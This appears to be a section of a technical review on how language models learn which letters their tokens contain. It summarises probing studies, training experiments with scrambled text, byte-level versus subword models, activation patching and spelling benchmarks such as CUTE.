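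Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained classifiers to decide whether a token contains a given letter. The classifiers worked for letters in any position and for tokens of any length or frequency, and worked better on larger models. Kaushal and Mahowald suggest two ways a model could learn which letters a token contains. First, some letters go with a grammatical role or a meaning, as *s* goes with plurals. Second, the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, splits the same word differently in different places, and this may help a model connect the whole word with its pieces.

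### Where the letters come from

A classifier can do well on this task without any spelling information, because token vectors carry clues to length and a ten-letter token is far more likely than a three-letter one to contain an *e*. Short words, for example, are often frequent function words. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, therefore matched the lengths of the tokens with and without each letter. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.0% for GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, and from 79.4% to 75.5% for GPT-2. Guessing gives 50%. They also point out that the higher accuracies in Kaushal and Mahowald's main table seem to cover only the letter *z*.

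To find the source of the remaining signal, Sato and Sasano trained a small GPT-style model on about 13 billion tokens of English web text, then trained it again on altered versions of the text. They did this with ordinary subword tokens and with whole words as tokens. The figures are the classifier's accuracy, with lengths matched:

| Training text | Subword tokens | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
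| Ordinary English | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| A fixed random string in place of each token | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| A new random letter in place of every letter | 58.2% | 50.0% |

In the second row, *she* always becomes the same string, such as *wij*. Sentences keep their grammar and content, but a word's letters are no longer regularly connected to its meaning. Sato and Sasano conclude from the 12.9-point drop that links between form and meaning play a strong role. The whole-word column is better evidence for this, because random strings also lack the English spelling patterns that connect one chunk of a word to the next, and a whole-word model doesn't split words into chunks. Its accuracy still fell to chance.

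"Meaning" includes grammar here. When Sato and Sasano removed endings such as *-ed* and *-ly* from the training words, leaving only the stems, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.3%. They also tested for families such as *slip*, *slide* and *slope*, which share both letters and a sense of sliding. For each target letter, they trained and tested the classifier on tokens with different neighbouring letters, so that it couldn't learn about *l* from some *sl-* words and then be tested on others. This lowered accuracy by three to four points. Pimentel and colleagues found only a weak link between form and meaning in English, so each of these cues is plausibly weak.

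The third row should have been a baseline of 50%, since random letters have no words, grammar or meaning. The extra eight points come from the tokenizer, which uses byte-pair encoding to build tokens by applying a list of merges in a fixed order. If the rule that joins *b* and *c* comes before the rule that joins *c* and *d*, a word beginning *abcd* splits into *a* and *bcd*. If the order is reversed, it splits into *ab* and *cd*. The letters inside one token therefore affect which tokens can come next, and a model can pick this up as it learns to predict the next token. Sato and Sasano tested this with an artificial tokenizer that contained every string of one to three letters. Accuracy on random text was 62.4%, but fell to 50.1% when they replaced each token with a random one of the same length, which erased the effects of the merge order.

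English spelling adds its own constraints. Sato and Sasano split words into fixed three-letter pieces without merge rules, so *enterprise* became *ent*, *erp*, *ris* and *e*. Accuracy was 80.3% for pieces that follow another piece and 50.1% for pieces at the start of a word. They attribute the gap to the preceding letters, which limit what a piece can contain. That explanation can't be complete, because *ent* also limits the letters that come after it, and a model that predicts the next piece should learn that too.

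These experiments used one small model and only English. GPT-J scored 17 points higher than that model, and the source of its extra spelling information is unknown. It may come from explicit spelling help on the web, such as word lists, which Sato and Sasano say they could not fully exclude.

If models recover spelling only in part, supplying it directly might help them. Itzhak and Levy tried putting spelling into the vectors before training and found no significant effect on how a language model's training converged. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports improvements across benchmarks from a method that keeps the spelling in place throughout. Each token's vector is the average of an ordinary table vector and a spelling vector:

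spelling vector = (1/α) Σ RoPE(e_b, i)

The sum runs over up to 16 bytes of the token, e_b is a learned vector for the byte at position i, and α is a scaling constant. RoPE rotates each byte's vector by an amount that depends on its position, so *dog* and *god* get different sums. This resembles combining the letter-based and table vectors of 2015, which made perplexity slightly worse in Kim and colleagues' model.

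### A stored signal and a late one

The vectors in the lookup table are only the first layer of a model. *Character Information in Language Models*, from November 2026, follows letter information through the later layers of 16 open subword models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict properties such as a word's last letter, always testing them on new words, and read the model's states at two places:

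- **The word's own tokens**, in the sentence *The word "cat" appears in this sentence.* The model has not yet processed anything except the words before *cat*, and no one has asked about letters.
- **The last token of a question**, such as *The last letter of the word "cat" is*, just before the model would answer.

The baseline for each classifier uses only simple facts about the word, chiefly its length and which letters it contains in any order. This baseline is hard to beat. It gets the last letter right 54.7% of the time, because words that contain *e* or *s* often end in that letter.

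At the word's own tokens, the classifiers beat the baseline in all 16 models at predicting the first letter, the last letter and the most frequent letter. The average margin for the last letter was 31 percentage points. About 70% of the signal was already in the token vectors before any layer had processed them, though the share was nearer 55% for the first letter. Larger models did not reliably store more spelling information.

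The question adds a second signal at the point where the model is about to answer. For four of the tasks, including the last letter, the difference between asking and not asking grew with model size. This growth came only from the later layers, as the signal in the first quarter of the network was much the same at every size. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had less last-letter information at the answer position than at the word (26 points above the baseline against 31), while the largest, Phi-4, had more (43 against 34). About 70% of the question's effect on the last letter depended on asking for that letter. A question about a different property, such as the word's length, added only 8%.

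The study doesn't identify what produces the late signal. The model might be computing the answer, combining information from several tokens of the word, or converting information it already stores into a form that a linear classifier can use.

The researchers' controls also removed several conclusions that a simpler analysis would have reached:

| Apparent finding | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
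| Half of the last-letter signal at the end of the prompt remains without the question | Compare with the word-only baseline instead of always guessing the commonest letter | None of it remains |
| Models encode how often a letter occurs in a word | Include word length in the baseline | Only 2 of 16 models beat the baseline |
| As models grow, their own answers catch up with the classifier's on the last letter | Use a scale that does not compress scores near 100% | No reliable trend |
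| A question placed before the word changes how the model encodes the word | Change the preceding words without asking anything | *In the word* has a similar effect |

The counting result shows how hard such shortcuts can be to remove. Only fairly long words can contain the same letter three times, so length alone predicted the count 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always giving the most common answer. The researchers rebuilt the test so that length no longer helped, but the baseline still reached 61%. About half of the questions with the answer "three" were about the letter *e*, and the count is always one in a word without repeated letters. After the researchers removed those clues as well, 14 of the 16 models beat the baseline.

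*Character Information in Language Models* has no control with random labels, and its 16 models come from seven related families, so they aren't independent evidence for a trend with model size. It also shows only what a classifier can read from the models, not whether the models use it.

### Copying text without spaces

Byte-level models have no tokenizer, so one question is whether word-like units can still form in them. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte-level and subword models of matching sizes on the same web text. The byte-level models predicted text better when the number of parameters was the same, but the subword models did better when the amount of computation was the same.

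The researchers studied how their byte-level model with one billion parameters copies phrases of six five-letter words, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily", with the spaces removed. The model processed each phrase twice in a row, and the researchers recorded the attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on every earlier position. In the middle layers, the weights were concentrated on a few positions near the ends of the original words, and several letters in a row drew on the same position. If the model copied byte by byte, each new letter would draw mainly on its counterpart in the original.

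The model therefore seems to collect information about a chunk of text at the chunk's end. This resembles the boundary units that Kementchedjhieva and Lopez, and later Hahn and Baroni, found in much smaller wordless models. The evidence comes from only ten phrases, and the model's input and training gave it some help with forming chunks. The input included learned vectors for the most recent runs of five to eight bytes, and for the first 30% of training the model processed bytes in averaged groups of four.

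### Changing the computation

An attention map, like a list of nearest neighbours, describes numbers inside a network without showing that the predictions depend on them. Researchers can test for that dependence with an intervention, in which they alter the numbers and measure what happens to the output. If the predictions change, they depended on the altered numbers. This test does not require choosing a similarity measure.

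A common intervention is activation patching, which Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, used to study why subword models count letters badly. They ran a model on a clean prompt, such as one asking for the number of *a*'s in *apple*, and on a corrupted prompt that asked for the *p*'s instead. Then they copied one internal state from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured how far this restored the clean answer:

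restored = (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted)

Here Δ is the model's score for the clean prompt's answer minus its average score for the likeliest wrong answers. If Δ is 2 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 0.5 after patching, the patched state restores half of the difference. A negative fraction means that patching the state lowers Δ further.

The models did little better than chance at choosing between letter counts of one, two and three, yet Datta and colleagues could read the counts from early and middle layers with a classifier. They then used patching to trace the failure to a few components in the last layers that lowered the right answer's score. The patching is stronger evidence than the classifier. Datta and colleagues balanced the words for each letter by count but describe no matching by length, so the classifier may have relied partly on the kind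 of shortcut that undermined the first counting test in *Character Information in Language Models*.

Wang and colleagues intervened on their byte-level model by making some of its layers work on chunks instead of bytes:

1. A smaller byte-level model processes the prompt. Each byte that it finds hard to predict starts a new chunk, and chunks average about four bytes.
2. The large model's early layers process every byte as usual.
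3. For a chosen range of layers, one vector replaces each chunk. It is the average of the chunk's byte states.
4. The change that these layers make to a chunk's vector is added to the bytes from the end of that chunk up to the end of the next one.
5. The remaining layers process every byte again.

When layers 21 to 27 of the model's 28 ran on chunks, without further training, its scores stayed close to normal on tests of knowledge, letter manipulation and reading text in images. The scores dropped when the range started earlier than about layer 17. So a quarter of the layers can run on units about the size of a short word, which the attention maps alone could not show.

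How much this shows about word structure depends on two missing comparisons. The first is a subword model that loses a similar amount of detail. Wang and colleagues applied the same procedure to their subword model, but four subword tokens cover about 18 bytes, or several words, so that model lost far more detail than the byte-level one. Its scores fell for almost every range of layers, and they conclude that the byte-level model's tolerance is a special property. The second is chunks with random boundaries, which they didn't test. If those had worked equally well, the late layers might tolerate blurring wherever the boundaries fall. Antall and Saha used consistently wrong word splits in Tagalog for this purpose.

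The byte-level model's prediction errors also show a chunk structure, with the error concentrated at the starts of chunks. For 57% of bytes the error was below 0.1 bits, meaning that the model was almost certain of the next byte. When Wang and colleagues averaged these errors over the subword model's tokens, the distribution closely matched that model's own. Much of this reflects English rather than the network, since the end of *elephant* is easier to predict than its beginning for any good predictor.

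### Spelling tests

CUTE, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether a model can spell words and edit them. One question asks for an *l* after every *t* in *little*, and the right answer is *litltlle*. Wang and colleagues gave both kinds of model extra training that included CUTE-style exercises, so the scores show how well each can learn the tasks, and not what it picked up from ordinary text. At one billion parameters, the byte-level model averaged 99.6% and the subword model 76.4%. The table shows some of the tasks:

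| Task | Byte-level model | Subword model |
|---|---|---|
| Spell a word | 99.8% | 68.6% |
| Insert letters in a word | 99.2% | 23.2% |
| Swap letters in a word | 99.6% | 9.6% |
| Insert letters in a random string | 100.0% | 92.2% |
| Swap letters in a random string | 100.0% | 73.1% |
| Swap words in a sentence | 98.0% | 97.5% |

The subword model was much better with random strings than with real words. A tokenizer has no single token for a string like *bdj* and tends to break it into small pieces, which expose the letters. The model had evidently learned what inserting and swapping mean, but it failed when a familiar word was a single token. More parameters helped only a little. With three billion, the subword model still swapped letters correctly in only 18% of words.

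Word-sized units can also weaken spelling in byte-level models. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, compared pure byte-level models with hierarchical ones, in which some layers work on whole words to save computation. They trained 12-layer models on a billion words of ordinary text and then on CUTE exercises. The pure byte-level model scored 94.0%, a subword model 35.5%, and a model with ten of its 12 layers on words 0.0%. The score rose to 64.0% when those ten layers used bytes only for attention, which combines information from different positions. It was 1.4% when they used bytes only for the feed-forward steps, which process each position separately.

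Edman and Fraser's weakest models had most of their layers on words from the start of training. Wang and colleagues, who found that seven layers can run on chunks without harm, changed a quarter of the layers in a model that had already learned to handle bytes. These differences may explain why the results seem to conflict. Model size also matters. Edman and Fraser's 24-layer models with half of their layers on words scored between 91.7% and 96.3%, compared with 97.5% for the pure byte-level model. The gap widened again when CUTE exercises made up only 1% of the extra training.

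### Converting a subword model to bytes

In *One Byte, One Token*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3.8-27B, a subword model with 27 billion parameters, into a byte-level model. The original vocabulary already included the 256 single bytes, so they deleted the vectors for all longer tokens, kept the rest of the network and continued training on Chinese and English text. The converted model matched the original within sampling error on several tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. It scored four to six points lower on others, including a Chinese exam, and produced Chinese text at about a quarter of the speed.

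It handled letters better, with its CUTE score without step-by-step reasoning rising from 75.2% to 84.0%. Wang and colleagues' 99.6% isn't comparable because they used different tasks and trained on similar exercises. The gains were larger in Chinese, where accuracy at swapping characters in one benchmark rose from 48.5% to 91.5%.

The converted model was less accurate than the original on questions about the characters. When asked which of four characters sounds the same as a given one, the original was right 96.5% of the time and the converted model 57.5%. In 71 of its 85 wrong answers, the converted model chose the first option. Accuracy fell from 63.0% to 47.0% at counting the strokes in a character, and from 98.0% to 91.5% at giving a single character's pronunciation.

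The original model received almost every Chinese character as a token, or part of one, with its own vector, and training could link that vector to a pronunciation. The converted model receives three bytes, whose values give little hint of how the character sounds. It handles the byte sequences themselves well. In copying 12,126 characters twice, it made one mistake and the original made three.

A small test during training points to the same cause. After the first stage, the model could not give the Chinese for any of 12 technical terms such as *gradient descent*, although it answered 11 or 12 of the questions correctly when they included the English term. After part of a second stage, which added encyclopedia text, it gave all 12 in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model had kept the concepts but lost their connection to Chinese word forms. Pronunciations and stroke counts had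 not fully recovered by the end of training.

Step-by-step reasoning helped the two models unequally. With it, the original almost caught up with the converted model on CUTE, scoring 89.4% against 91.2%, presumably because a subword model can write out a word's letters one at a time before editing them. On homophones, reasoning raised the converted model's score to 88%, still behind the original's 99%. On stroke counts, the converted model scored 34% against the original's 69%.
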